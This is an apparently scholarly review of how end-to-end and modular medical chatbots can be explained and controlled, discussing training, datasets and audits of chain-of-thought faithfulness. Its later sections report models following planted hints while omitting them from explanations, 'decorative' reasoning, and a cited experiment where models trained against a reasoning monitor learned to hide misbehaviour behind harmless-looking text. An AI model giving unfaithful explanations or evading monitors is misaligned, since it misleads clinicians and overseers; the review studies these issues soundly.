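# Interpretability and controllability of end-to-end medical chatbots

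## How end-to-end medical chatbots work and what critics say they lack

A medical chatbot is a program that exchanges written messages with a patient about a health problem. It may ask about symptoms, name possible causes, recommend a treatment or tell the patient to see a doctor. An end-to-end chatbot uses one trained model to produce each reply directly from the conversation so far. A modular chatbot instead divides the work among separate components, which interpret the patient's message, record the information in it, choose the next step and write the reply.

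Critics of the end-to-end design say nobody can explain or control it well enough for clinical use. They recommend a structured dialogue policy, a handwritten or learned rule that chooses each step from a set of options people can inspect, before the system writes anything. Researchers first made this criticism of fairly small models trained on recorded consultations. Patients now mostly use other kinds of systems, such as ChatGPT, which runs on general-purpose language models. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions.

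### From a parent's message to a reply

Suppose a parent writes that a child has had a cough and a fever for three days. An end-to-end chatbot handles this message as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. The part that does this is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *MedDialog*, give the usual formula for the probability of a reply:

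$$p_\theta(t \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(t_i \mid s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here *s* is the source, the conversation so far, which at this point is only the parent's message. The reply *t* consists of *n* tokens, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each factor on the right is the probability the model gives to one token of the reply, given the conversation and the tokens already produced. The product of these factors is the probability of the complete reply.

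To train their models, Zeng and colleagues cut each recorded consultation into pairs. Every doctor's message became a target *t*, and everything that patient and doctor had written before it became the source *s*. The 2.7 million Chinese conversations set aside for training yielded 4.5 million such pairs. Training then looks for the parameters that make the doctors' actual replies as probable as possible:

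$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{(s,t) \in D} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

*D* is the collection of pairs, and θ* is the best set of parameters. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to compute. Suppose the doctor in one transcript answered the parent with "Any wheezing?" If the model gave "Any" a probability of 0.1 and then "wheezing?" a probability of 0.4, the whole reply had a probability of 0.04. A training step on this pair shifts θ slightly to raise that probability.

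The training objective has no term for whether the diagnosis was right or whether the child recovered, and it gives a careless reply as much weight as a careful one of the same length. *Classification as Decoder* (Shleifer, Chablani and colleagues, 2019) notes that a model trained this way therefore reproduces the typos and inaccuracies that occur often in its data.

The trained model's answers also depend partly on chance. Zeng and colleagues drew each token at random from the fifty most likely candidates, so the same message could produce a question one time and a drug recommendation the next. Their three models' answers also differed widely. When a parent described a child's itchy eczema, which had come back at every change of season since the age of one, the doctor in the transcript referred the family to a dermatology institute. One model asked to see the skin, another suggested ketoconazole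 cream, and the third recommended a nightly tablet of ebastine, an antihistamine. For a patient who had been hoarse for years, one model recommended a laryngoscopy both if the throat was abnormal and if it was normal.

A developer might want to know whether the first model asked to see the skin because the description was too vague or because dermatologists often write that sentence. Without probing the network itself, the developer has only the text and the token probabilities as evidence.

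### The transcripts

The objective requires many recorded consultations, which are hard to obtain because of privacy concerns. Zeng and colleagues built the MedDialog dataset from websites where patients consult doctors in writing. It contains 3.4 million Chinese conversations and 0.26 million English ones. The Chinese conversations come from the platform Haodf, date from 2010 to 2020 and cover 172 medical specialties. The English conversations come from iCliniq and HealthcareMagic and cover 96 specialties.

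Other collections contain longer conversations but fewer of them. *BP4ER* (2024), a study of medical dialogue generation, uses two of these. MedDG has 17,000 dialogues about 12 digestive diseases, averaging roughly ten rounds each, and KaMed has more than 63,000 dialogues about over 300 diseases, averaging roughly twelve. *Building a Chinese Medical Dialogue System* (2024) describes a larger set, with millions of consultations from another Chinese platform, Quick Doctor.

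The length of these conversations limits what a model can learn from them. Every conversation in the English part of MedDialog has exactly two messages, one from the patient and one from the doctor. A model trained on that part alone gets no examples of a doctor asking a question and then using the answer. The Chinese conversations average 3.3 messages, which leaves room for only one or two replies from the doctor. That is few for a case like a feverish child, where much depends on follow-up questions.

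Doctors on these sites also do several things in one message. In a sample consultation in Zeng and colleagues' paper, a parent reports that a baby's eyes are red. The doctor's first message thanks the parent, diagnoses blepharitis (an inflammation of the eyelids), says the photograph is unclear and asks whether the baby scratches the eyes. The transcript doesn't label these functions, and the model learns to produce messages that mix them.

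Imitating doctors also limits how well a chatbot can perform. Zeng and colleagues asked five students to rate replies to 100 questions about COVID-19 on a scale from 1 to 5. The best model scored 2.93 for relevance, and the real doctors' replies scored only 3.42, so a model that copied these doctors perfectly would have scored no higher than 3.42 with the same students. The raters were not practising clinicians, so their ratings are weak evidence of medical quality.

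### The same message in a modular system

A modular system produces readable records as it turns the parent's message into a reply. The dialogue state is an explicit record of what the conversation has established so far, such as which symptoms are present, absent or not yet asked about. A dialogue act is the function of a message, such as asking about a symptom or giving advice. The dialogue policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on the dialogue state.

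Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A benchmark for automatic medical consultation system*, turn these definitions into labels. They mark each symptom in a conversation as positive, negative or not sure. They divide dialogue acts into requests, which ask for information, and informs, which give it, then subdivide both by content, such as symptoms, causes, drug recommendations and precautions. Including a label for everything else, there are 16 categories. The table below labels the parent's message in the same way. The table's clinical content is only an illustration.

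| Component | What it produces |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Act: inform, symptom. Content: cough, fever, three days |
| State tracking | Cough: present. Fever: present. Duration: three days. Fast breathing: not yet asked. Drinking: not yet asked |
| Policy | Next act: request, symptom. Content: fast breathing |
| Wording | "Is your child breathing faster than usual?" |

If the parent answers that breathing is normal but the child will hardly drink, the tracker updates two entries and the policy chooses again. A reviewer can check each line separately. If the system fails to account for the fever, the state shows whether the understanding component missed it. If the clinic wants the question about drinking to come first, and the policy is a written list of rules, someone can reorder them. A learned policy is harder to read because, although the state and the chosen act remain visible, the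 step from one to the other may run through a neural network.

In *MEDCOD*, Compton, Valmianski and colleagues (2021) built a system of this kind for history taking, the part of a consultation in which a doctor collects facts through a series of mostly closed questions. A tracker stores the patient's age and sex, the reason for the visit and the findings so far. An expert system picks the next finding to ask about, using a knowledge base of 830 diseases and 2,052 findings. A language model then writes the question, guided by one code that specifies the finding and another that sets the tone, such as empathy. They describe this as separating "what" to ask from "how" to ask it.

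A language model that only words the questions can still change the clinical content of an earlier decision, so the separation holds only if the wording matches that decision. If the chosen finding is abdominal pain, they note, the system must not ask about severe abdominal pain, because a patient with mild pain would then answer no.

The design is still used with current models. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026), a doctor agent checks which items in a clinical workflow are complete and chooses what to ask about next, giving priority to mandatory and high-risk items. A language model then words the question.

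Modular systems have well-known weaknesses. Zhi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in their survey of the field, *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue*, that errors pass from one component to the next. If the understanding component misses a fever, every later component works from a false record. Compton and colleagues say that older modular systems produced stiff, unnatural replies. Shleifer and colleagues, who also criticize free text generation, considered modular designs too cumbersome for primary care because someone would have to list a very large number of symptoms, diagnoses and remedies in advance.

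### The criticism of 2022 and its forerunners

Chen and colleagues wrote that the replies of end-to-end chatbots built on unlabelled transcripts "lack interpretability and controllability", which they regarded as a strong limitation in healthcare. They did not define either term. Interpretability usually means that people can find out why a system produced an answer. Controllability is the degree to which those responsible for a system can set, limit and change its behaviour and predict the result.

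The sentence appears in Chen and colleagues' review of earlier work, with no experiment or citation to support it. Their own experiments use IMCS-21, a set of consultations that medical students labelled by hand, to test models for five tasks: finding medical terms, classifying dialogue acts, inferring which symptoms the patient has, writing a report, and learning which symptom to ask about next. They don't test an end-to-end chatbot, so they have no comparison to offer. Even their dialogue policy only exchanges symptom names with a patient simulator, a program that plays the patient from a stored case, so it never processes a parent's sentences. They leave a simulator that uses ordinary language to future work.

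They begin the same passage by suggesting that learning from real consultations and imitating the doctors "may be the best strategy". They object to transcripts without labels, because a model learns replies from them but no named states or acts.

Compton and colleagues had already made the point about control in 2021, writing that end-to-end systems "suffer from poor control over the system's output" and need large amounts of data to pick up medical knowledge indirectly. They too stated this as background. Shleifer and colleagues, however, had run a comparison in 2019.

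Researchers used 300,000 consultations from a primary care service to train a model that generates replies freely. As an alternative, they trained a classifier that processes the same kind of conversation but can only choose among 187 classes of reply, each with a stored text that experts can edit. Both systems suggested replies to a doctor and did not write to patients directly. Doctors compared the suggestions with the original doctor's replies in 775 new conversations, and judged 18% of the generated replies and 12% of the selected ones to be worse. The stored texts are also easy to correct. If the recommended amount of sleep changes from 6–8 hours to 7–9, an expert can edit one message and the system will immediately give the new advice, without retraining.

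This supports the claim about control, at least for wording, but not the claim about explanation. The classifier keeps no dialogue state, and a neural network maps the conversation to one of the 187 classes. Experts fully control what each reply contains, but they have no explanation of why the network chose it. A chatbot can therefore be controllable without being interpretable, and evidence for one of these properties, which Chen and colleagues mention together, is not evidence for the other.

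### General models with instructions

The chatbots in these papers learned their behaviour from consultations, but a developer in 2026 can instead take a general language model and describe the behaviour in a page of instructions. *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a page in full. The instructions are to act as an experienced clinician in an outpatient clinic, ask one question at a time and finish within 15 turns. Before each turn, a program inserts the patient's initial details, the conversation so far and the turn number. The model must return either its next question or a final answer with a diagnosis, step-by-step reasoning, a list of drugs with a reason for each, and a summary of symptoms, history and allergies. Nobody has to collect paediatric transcripts or write a rule about fever for the model to handle the child with the cough.

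Niu and colleagues gave these instructions to nine general models and three with additional medical training, and had each one question simulated patients based on the hospital records of 437 people. Another AI model scored the consultations, and clinicians checked a sample of its judgements. GPT-5.5, a general model, had the highest overall score, 3.76 out of 5. The best of the medically trained models, HuatuoGPT-o1, scored 3.57. A developer can therefore reach this level without a specially trained medical model. The gap does not show that medical training is useless, because the models also differ in size and in many other ways.

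General models can also receive medical training. OpenAI uses dedicated training to improve the models behind health conversations, and measures progress with scenarios and scoring rubrics that it develops with hundreds of physicians. The change since 2020 has also been more gradual than it looks, because two of the three models that Zeng and colleagues tested had already learned from general Chinese text or everyday chat before they were trained on consultations.

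An instructed general model is still an end-to-end chatbot by the definition given at the start. Zhi and colleagues describe the underlying assumption using two terms. Here *s*ₜ is the patient's true condition at turn *t* (no longer the source text), which nobody observes directly, and *H*ₜ is the conversation up to that turn. A standard language model treats the conversation as a stand-in for the condition, *s*ₜ ≈ *H*ₜ, and generates its reply without estimating the condition separately. The program in *AIPatient Arena* works this way. Outside the model, it stores the patient's initial details, the transcript and a turn counter, and no component lists the open questions.

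One pattern in the results fits this description. The models scored between 4.43 and 4.99 for how they asked questions, but between 2.08 and 3.02 for covering the information a clinician needs. GPT-5.5 failed to ask about past medical history 93% of the time, although the required final summary has a field for it. A running list of unasked topics would have shown this omission, but the experiment does not test whether the list would have corrected it. The figures also become outdated quickly. OpenAI reports that every GPT-5.6 model outperformed GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of difficult health tasks.

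Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Accounting for Irregular State Transitions through Belief Estimation in Online Medical Consultation*, where they renew the case for explicit states in light of current models. They distinguish the state of a consultation (its present focus and the information this requires) from the system's belief about that state, the action it selects and the reply it writes. When they supplied the true state to the systems they compared, every system's replies moved closer to what the real physicians had written, by an average of 5.58 points on BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning.

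So these models did not extract from the conversation all the information that an explicit state could have provided. But the system in the experiment receives a correct state, which a working chatbot would have to infer. A label for the true focus of a consultation may also give clues to what the physician wrote next, which would raise the similarity score whether or not the advice improved.

Unlike the models of 2020, instructed models also let anyone change a sentence in the instructions and see the effect within seconds, or require the model to write out its reasons, as Niu and colleagues did. Taken literally, the 2022 sentence no longer fits such systems. It is still unclear whether the model reliably follows the instruction and whether the written reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Some developers have combined the two designs by keeping a language model inside a predefined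 workflow, and Zhi and colleagues count Google's AMIE among these systems.

### The argument in five premises

The sentence by Chen and colleagues compresses a longer argument, which can be set out as follows.

1. An end-to-end model keeps no explicit dialogue state and makes no explicit decision before it writes.
2. For that reason, nobody can explain its answers.
3. For the same reason, nobody can steer it reliably.
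4. Clinical use requires both explanation and control.
5. A structured dialogue policy supplies both at an acceptable cost.

The first premise describes a design, and it is true of the systems above as long as it includes the word "explicit". A model that answers the parent sensibly must represent the fever in some way in its internal calculations, but not in a form that a clinician can read or correct. The premise is weaker when the instructions require a written summary of the findings, especially if the model must update it at every turn.

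The second and third premises rest on the unstated assumption that explanation and control require an explicit record. Researchers might instead explain a model's replies by studying the reasoning text it writes or by taking measurements inside the network. Developers might control replies through instructions, further training and checks on the finished reply. Shleifer and colleagues' classifier is already one counterexample, since it provides tight control over wording without any state.

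The fourth premise is more a medical and legal claim than a computing one. Someone could accept the first three and still hold that good trial results are enough, as they are for some drugs whose mechanism nobody understands. Whether they are enough may also depend on the setting. A doctor who reads each suggestion before it goes out can catch an odd reply about the child's cough, but a parent using the chatbot alone at night may not.

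The fifth premise is a comparison, and some of the drawbacks it involves are already visible. Chen and colleagues had to label 4,116 consultations by hand to cover ten childhood diseases, while the unlabelled Chinese part of MedDialog is more than 800 times as large. Compton and colleagues depended on a knowledge base that medical experts keep up to date. The patient is also worse off if the parent mentions a seizure in the third message and none of the system's possible actions covers it.

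If clinical use requires both explanation and control, the case against end-to-end chatbots succeeds if either the second or the third premise is true. The case for structured policies also needs the fifth premise, because structured policies could fail the same requirements.

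## What it means to explain a medical chatbot's answer

Critics who say nobody can explain an end-to-end chatbot's answers may mean different things. People use "interpretability" for an account of how a model computes, the true reason behind one answer, a good medical reason to ask a certain question at a certain moment, and a record that lets an investigator trace an error. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026), a study of philosophical views on medical explanation, concludes that no single standard fits every case, because different clinical tasks, levels of analysis and decisions call for different kinds of explanation. A chatbot can therefore be explainable for one purpose but not for another.

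### Four explanations of one question

Suppose the parent of the child with the cough and the three-day fever gets the reply "Is he breathing fast?"

An engineer may want a mechanistic explanation of which parts of the network respond to "cough" and "fever", and how their activity makes the token "breathing" more probable. Such an explanation could cover thousands of replies at once, but it would be of no use to the parent.

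A faithful explanation identifies what caused the model to give a particular reply. If the model asked about a child's breathing because the message mentioned a fever, "because he has a fever" is a faithful explanation. The model would probably have asked something else about a child without a fever. But if the model asks about breathing whenever a message contains the words "child" and "cough", that explanation is false as a description of the model, even if a paediatrician would agree with it.

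A doctor would more likely want the clinical reason for asking this question now. Fast breathing in a child with a cough and fever can be a sign of pneumonia, and the answer affects how soon somebody should examine him, so the question comes before one about, say, his sleep. This reason is about the patient, and doctors can judge it by medical standards. It would still be a good reason if the chatbot had picked the question at random.

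If the parent answered "a bit", the chatbot recommended rest at home, and the child turned out to have pneumonia, an investigator would need a record of what happened. This would include the exact messages, the version of the model and its instructions, how the system interpreted "a bit", and what selected the advice. A modular system stores the interpretation in its dialogue state, and some designs also store a probability for each disease. An end-to-end chatbot's log contains the messages and settings but not the interpretation. The investigator can rerun the model with different wording, but this shows how the model tends to behave, which is weaker evidence about what happened that night.

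Having one of these explanations does not guarantee the others. A handwritten rule to ask about breathing after cough and fever gives a faithful explanation and a clear record, but the clinical reason is missing if the rule's author has left without recording it. A language model can easily supply the clinical reason for a question without showing what caused the model to ask it.

### What doctors leave out of transcripts

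A model that learns from recorded consultations could learn to give reasons if the doctors gave them, but doctors who answer patients online mostly type questions and conclusions. *Reasoning Like a Doctor* (2024) divides their unwritten reasoning into two processes. Abductive reasoning produces diagnoses that would explain the findings. Deductive reasoning then tests each diagnosis by checking whether the findings support it, refute it or are irrelevant to it. For the coughing child, a doctor might think of a cold, bronchiolitis and pneumonia, then ask about breathing to tell a mild illness from a serious one, but only the question would appear in the transcript.

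Training rewards the model for reproducing the question in the training dialogue, however it arrives at it. It can learn that "breathing" often follows "cough" and "fever" without learning anything about pneumonia. According to *Medical Dialogue Generation via Intuitive-then-Analytical Differential Diagnosis* (2024), earlier dialogue generators neglected to model the diagnostic process, and clinicians and patients find it hard to accept replies without a clear diagnostic basis. The paper's system first produces a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain the symptoms, then refines the list and uses it to generate the reply. Readers can check the list, but giving it to the model doesn't guarantee that it affects the reply.

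Doctors also rely on facts that are not in the text. In the MedDialog consultation about a baby's red eyes, the doctor refers to a photograph, which a model trained only on the text never receives. Other doctors may remember the family from an earlier visit or know that influenza is spreading at the local school. When a reply depends partly on such facts, the model still has to predict it from the text alone. It can't learn the doctor's true reason from the transcript, but it can find another reason that fits the reply.

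### Reasons that sound right and reasons that are right

This describes models trained on transcripts, but a general language model can write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before its answer. It might write that three days of cough and fever could indicate a chest infection, that fast breathing would be a warning sign, and that it should therefore ask about breathing. It can do this without anyone having put those reasons in a transcript.

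Many researchers accept a model's chain of thought as an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 papers from mid-2024 to mid-2025 that used chains of thought. GPT-4o sorted the papers by the claims they made, and people checked the results for high-stakes fields. In 21.7% of the papers, and in 14 of the 35 medical ones, the method or the safety argument depended on the chain being a true account of the model's computation.

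Whether it is one depends on the difference between a faithful explanation and a plausible one, which convinces its reader whether or not it is true. Barez and colleagues list four properties of a faithful explanation:

- The steps are causally relevant, so replacing one with its opposite should affect the answer.
- The answer depends on the stated reasoning and does not come from some unstated factor.
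- The explanation is complete enough to include every critical cause.
- The reasoning is sound by the standards of the field.

They are less strict about soundness, because a model can reason badly and describe that reasoning accurately. Such an explanation would be useful in a clinic. If the chatbot overlooked a patient's fever and wrote "no fever, so probably a cold", a doctor could spot the mistake.

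An explanation is dangerous when it is plausible but unfaithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found a model's explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians preferred the visible reasoning of OpenAI's o3 in 265 cases, and in 57.7% of these they also ranked its final output first of three. In 50 cases they rejected the reasoning as circular or invented, and in 98% of those they ranked the output second or third. A good answer may also have made the reasoning look better, so the figures don't show which judgment influenced the other. Still, physicians seem to judge the reasoning and the answer together, and they too trusted some wrong outputs and distrusted some correct ones.

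### How researchers test the stated reasons

Researchers can't check a chain of thought directly against the model's true reason, because they have no record of that reason. Instead, they change something and see whether the answer changes too. They may delete a fact the model cited or alter it, for instance from "fever" to "no fever". They may keep the patient's details the same but corrupt the reasoning text, then let the model continue from there to an answer. Or they may plant a misleading hint and check whether the model's explanation mentions using it.

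Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, turn the deletion test into a score:

$$\text{CFS}(q,m) = \frac{|\{c \in C : A(q \setminus c) \neq A(q)\}|}{|C|}$$

The causal faithfulness score (CFS) is the share of cited clinical concepts whose removal from the question changes the model's answer. Here *q* is the question, *m* is the model, *C* is the set of clinical concepts that the model cited, *A*(*q*) is its original answer, and *A*(*q* \ *c*) is its answer after the researchers remove concept *c* from the question.

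In the paper's worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, and GPT-4o-mini cites five concepts to support its answer. Removing the heart defect changes the answer, but removing the facial features does not. Three of the five removals change the answer, which gives a score of 0.6. One of those three concepts is DiGeorge syndrome, a diagnosis that does not appear in the paper's case summary, so it is unclear what the researchers removed in that step.

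One weakness of these tests is that an answer may stay the same after a fact is deleted because the remaining facts are sufficient. A good paediatrician would ask the parent of a child with a fever and a cough about the child's breathing, and would ask the same if the parent had mentioned only the cough. Removing the fever would then change nothing, although it was part of the reason for the question. One remedy is to remove all the cited facts together. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes an audit that first checks whether each value the model cites matches the patient's record. It then measures sufficiency (whether the cited evidence alone supports the same prediction) and comprehensiveness (whether the prediction changes when all of that evidence is hidden).

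A changed answer is also ambiguous. Barez and colleagues point out that an edited chain of thought may look unlike anything the model would write, and the model may be reacting to that oddity. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in clinical evaluation and likewise warns that a changed output doesn't by itself show that the original explanation was faithful.

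### What the audits of 2026 found

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and quoted the words in the question that it gave as evidence for each one. The researchers then blacked out the evidence for one step at a time and asked the question again. This changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

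They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which they consider likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. This result is weak because the models got 86 to 92 questions right at the start, leaving only 8 to 14 wrong answers per model from which to calculate the correction rate. The confidence interval excluded zero only for ChatGPT. Average accuracy fell by one to five points after the deletions, so the deletions spoiled a larger number of answers than they corrected.

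Bolla and colleagues found that a somewhat higher share of steps mattered. Across six models and 150 MedQA questions, removing a cited concept changed the answer for 23.3% of the concepts. The share was lowest for symptoms (19.2%) and highest for anatomical findings (31.8%). The low share for symptoms is a problem for chatbots, because a parent at home can report little else.

Their most surprising result is that correct answers had a lower average score (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398). They suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language. Uncertainty could also explain the result, because an unsure model may switch answers after almost any edit. Their data fit this explanation, since scores tended to be lower when a model answered the same question more consistently over ten runs (a correlation of −0.466). A low score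 on an easy question may therefore mean only that the model had more than enough evidence.

The largest audit, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), avoids part of this problem by checking the reasoning text as well as the answer. It covers about 364,000 responses from 14 models on four sets of medical questions. The researchers reversed findings in the questions ("reports fever" became "does not report fever"), swapped mild for severe or acute for chronic, and changed patients' age or sex. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly named the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model's reasoning was still about acute mountain sickness, and it gave the same answer.

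Eleven of the models supplied reasoning text. With these models, 72.9% of the edits left the answer unchanged and went unmentioned in the reasoning. The new fact appeared in only 10.5% of the reasoning texts. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. But a doctor reading the reasoning would often find no sign that, for example, the patient's fever had disappeared.

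A model might take the new fact into account without mentioning it, so Xu and colleagues added two more tests. When they deleted, replaced or reordered reasoning steps, accuracy changed by at most 1.6 points in 11 of the 14 models. When they asked nine of the open models to answer directly, without reasoning, the median difference in accuracy was 0.4 points in favour of the direct answers. The corruption test also has a limit, because the question stayed in view and a capable model could simply solve it again, which would be a safe way to handle damaged reasoning.

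They call this kind of text "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. An unfaithful chain is worse because it misdescribes what did drive the answer. Their evidence supports the milder term, "decorative". It comes mostly from small models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and they had no reasoning text from the three commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5). Results also varied by model. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason at length, ignored 51% of the edits, while HuatuoGPT-o1, trained for medical reasoning, ignored 80%.

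*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports an even lower figure for single steps. Across 486 medical questions, removing any one reasoning step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. The paper also describes a middle case, "scaffolding", in which writing out the reasoning improves accuracy even though no particular step is necessary. In that case, a doctor could trust the answer more because the model reasoned first, but would still have no grounds for believing the individual steps.

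### Hints that the models did not mention

Planted hints give clearer evidence that explanations leave out reasons, because the researchers know what influenced the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question saying that a particular option was correct. When the line named a wrong option, the models chose it 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of these cases, yet followed it about as often as the others. A model might reasonably assume that such a line comes from the examiner, so following it isn't necessarily poor medical judgement, but leaving it out of the explanation is harder to excuse.

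In another of their tests, they showed each model three sample questions in which the right answer was always option B, then a question in which it wasn't. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. In an earlier experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often fell for this pattern, and accuracy dropped by as much as 36%. Either newer models resist it better or these exam questions were too easy to reveal the weakness. Physicians who read the models' answers to 30 real patient questions flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings.

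Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated the hint test on a much larger set of 8,627 questions in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026). They compared a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct with a fabricated clinical claim supporting the same option. For 1,153 of the questions, they also checked whether the model's visible response mentioned the planted assertion or claim.

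| Model | Chose the wrong option after false evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omitted the false evidence | Response omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

All three models followed the bare assertion more often than the false evidence, and mentioned it less often. When GPT-5.4's response did not mention the assertion, the model had chosen the wrong option 61% of the time. Attributing the assertion to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 points, while attributing it to the patient raised the rate by 4. A parent who insists that their child just has a cold may therefore influence the model less than a mistaken note in the child's record.

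### What a chain of thought is still good for

The same experiment provides the best argument for keeping the reasoning text. Two of the models, both open, reveal their full chain of thought, which mentioned the planted claim in 81% to 98% of cases, far more often than most of the responses did. Linzmayer and Elhadad then gave the text to a second, weaker model and had it score how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had steered the answer. At a 5% false alarm rate, this monitor caught 46% of the corrupted answers from gpt-oss-120b's chain, and 78% once its instructions described what corrupted reasoning tends to look like. The best result from any model's response alone was 32%. They wrote those instructions after studying the same data, so a monitor would probably catch fewer cases elsewhere. The gap still matters in practice because the companies behind the leading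 models withhold the full chain from clinics and patients.

They also looked at 40 chains from the smallest model that ended in the planted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each chain at various points, placed the first part under a copy of the question without the hint, and let the model finish it 30 times. When the hint was false evidence, the probability of the planted answer reached one half about a third of the way through the chain. When it was a bare assertion, this happened about 72% of the way through. The text of the chain therefore carried the hint's influence into a conversation that no longer contained the hint, but it was incomplete as an explanation because it never mentioned the hint. They had no ordinary chains for comparison, so the late rise for assertions may partly reflect how any chain approaches its conclusion.

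A chain of thought can thus help a monitor without being a faithful explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that researchers have to demonstrate the two properties separately. In one of its case studies, a monitor succeeded although nobody had shown that the chain was faithful. In another, a monitor performed poorly despite evidence that the model represented the relevant information internally and that this information influenced the model's behaviour.

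Barez and colleagues set out further arguments from people who defend the chain of thought as an explanation, while disagreeing with some of those arguments. A textbook reason for a correct diagnosis helps a doctor verify it, even if the model reached the diagnosis by recalling a similar case. On hard problems, a model may need the written steps to reach the answer, so the text is part of the computation. Exam questions that models answer correctly nine times out of ten are a poor test of this. Humans also invent reasons after the fact, and doctors are still allowed to explain their decisions.

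Barez and colleagues object that a network carries out many computations in parallel, while a chain of thought describes a single sequence of steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, measurements inside the network showed that it partly used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying digits. Barez and colleagues also cite an experiment in which developers trained models against a monitor that read their reasoning, and the models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave. They argue that other people can check a doctor's account against documents and licensing, whereas researchers often accept a chain of thought without checking it.

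Much of this disagreement arises because people want explanations for different purposes. A doctor deciding whether "Is he breathing fast?" was a sensible question can judge the written reason on its medical merits, whether or not it reflects how the model chose the question. A developer who wants to know whether the chatbot will ask the same question when a parent doesn't mention a fever needs a faithful reason, and the audits give little ground for assuming that the chain contains one. An investigator can use the chain as a record of what the model wrote at the time, much like a clinician's note, but still has to test it. The same caution applies to models that write out a patient state and a doctor action before replying, because text in this more structured format can still be false.

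### Reading concepts from inside the network

Researchers can also bypass the text and measure activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes each token. One tool is the linear probe, which *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes as a small classifier trained to predict a label from these numbers while the model itself stays unchanged. Another is the sparse autoencoder, which translates the activations into a list of features, only a few of which are active for any one token. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) gives the general training objective:

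$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - \hat{h}_t \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)$$

Here *h*ₜ is the activations at token *t* of a text with *T* tokens, and *ĥ*ₜ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of them from the features *z*. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using too many features at once. If a feature is active mainly on notes about lung disease, researchers can label it "lung disease".

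Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for such features in 11 open models, using up to 8,617 hospital discharge notes that professional coders had labelled with diagnoses. They grouped the diagnoses into 17 broad chapters, such as respiratory or circulatory disease, and found matching features in every model. In one model family, the best single feature for a chapter had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.92. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen note from the chapter scores higher than a randomly chosen note from outside it, so 0.5 is chance.

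A feature can match a disease without influencing the answer. To test for influence, Vaidyanathan and colleagues strengthened the relevant concept inside each model while it chose among the 17 chapters. The probability of the correct choice rose by 0.1 to 7.8 percentage points, though for two of the 11 models the result was compatible with no effect. When three of the models wrote free-text diagnoses, the same intervention produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases. The models seem to use these concepts, but the effects are small.

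An orthopaedic resident and a medical student also compared pairs of answers to questions about muscles and bones. They preferred the answer with the stronger concept activation in 56% of all pairs, which is close to chance, but in 76% of the quarter of pairs with the largest difference in activation. This is an early sign, from two raters and one specialty, that activations might help select better answers.

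For the coughing child, a display of these features might show that the respiratory concept was active while the model generated "Is he breathing fast?", which the doctor would already have guessed. Seventeen chapters are too coarse to distinguish pneumonia from a cold, and they don't explain why the question about breathing came before one about drinking. The features are also less accurate outside hospital notes, and on questions written by patients they kept between 45% and 86% of their advantage over chance.

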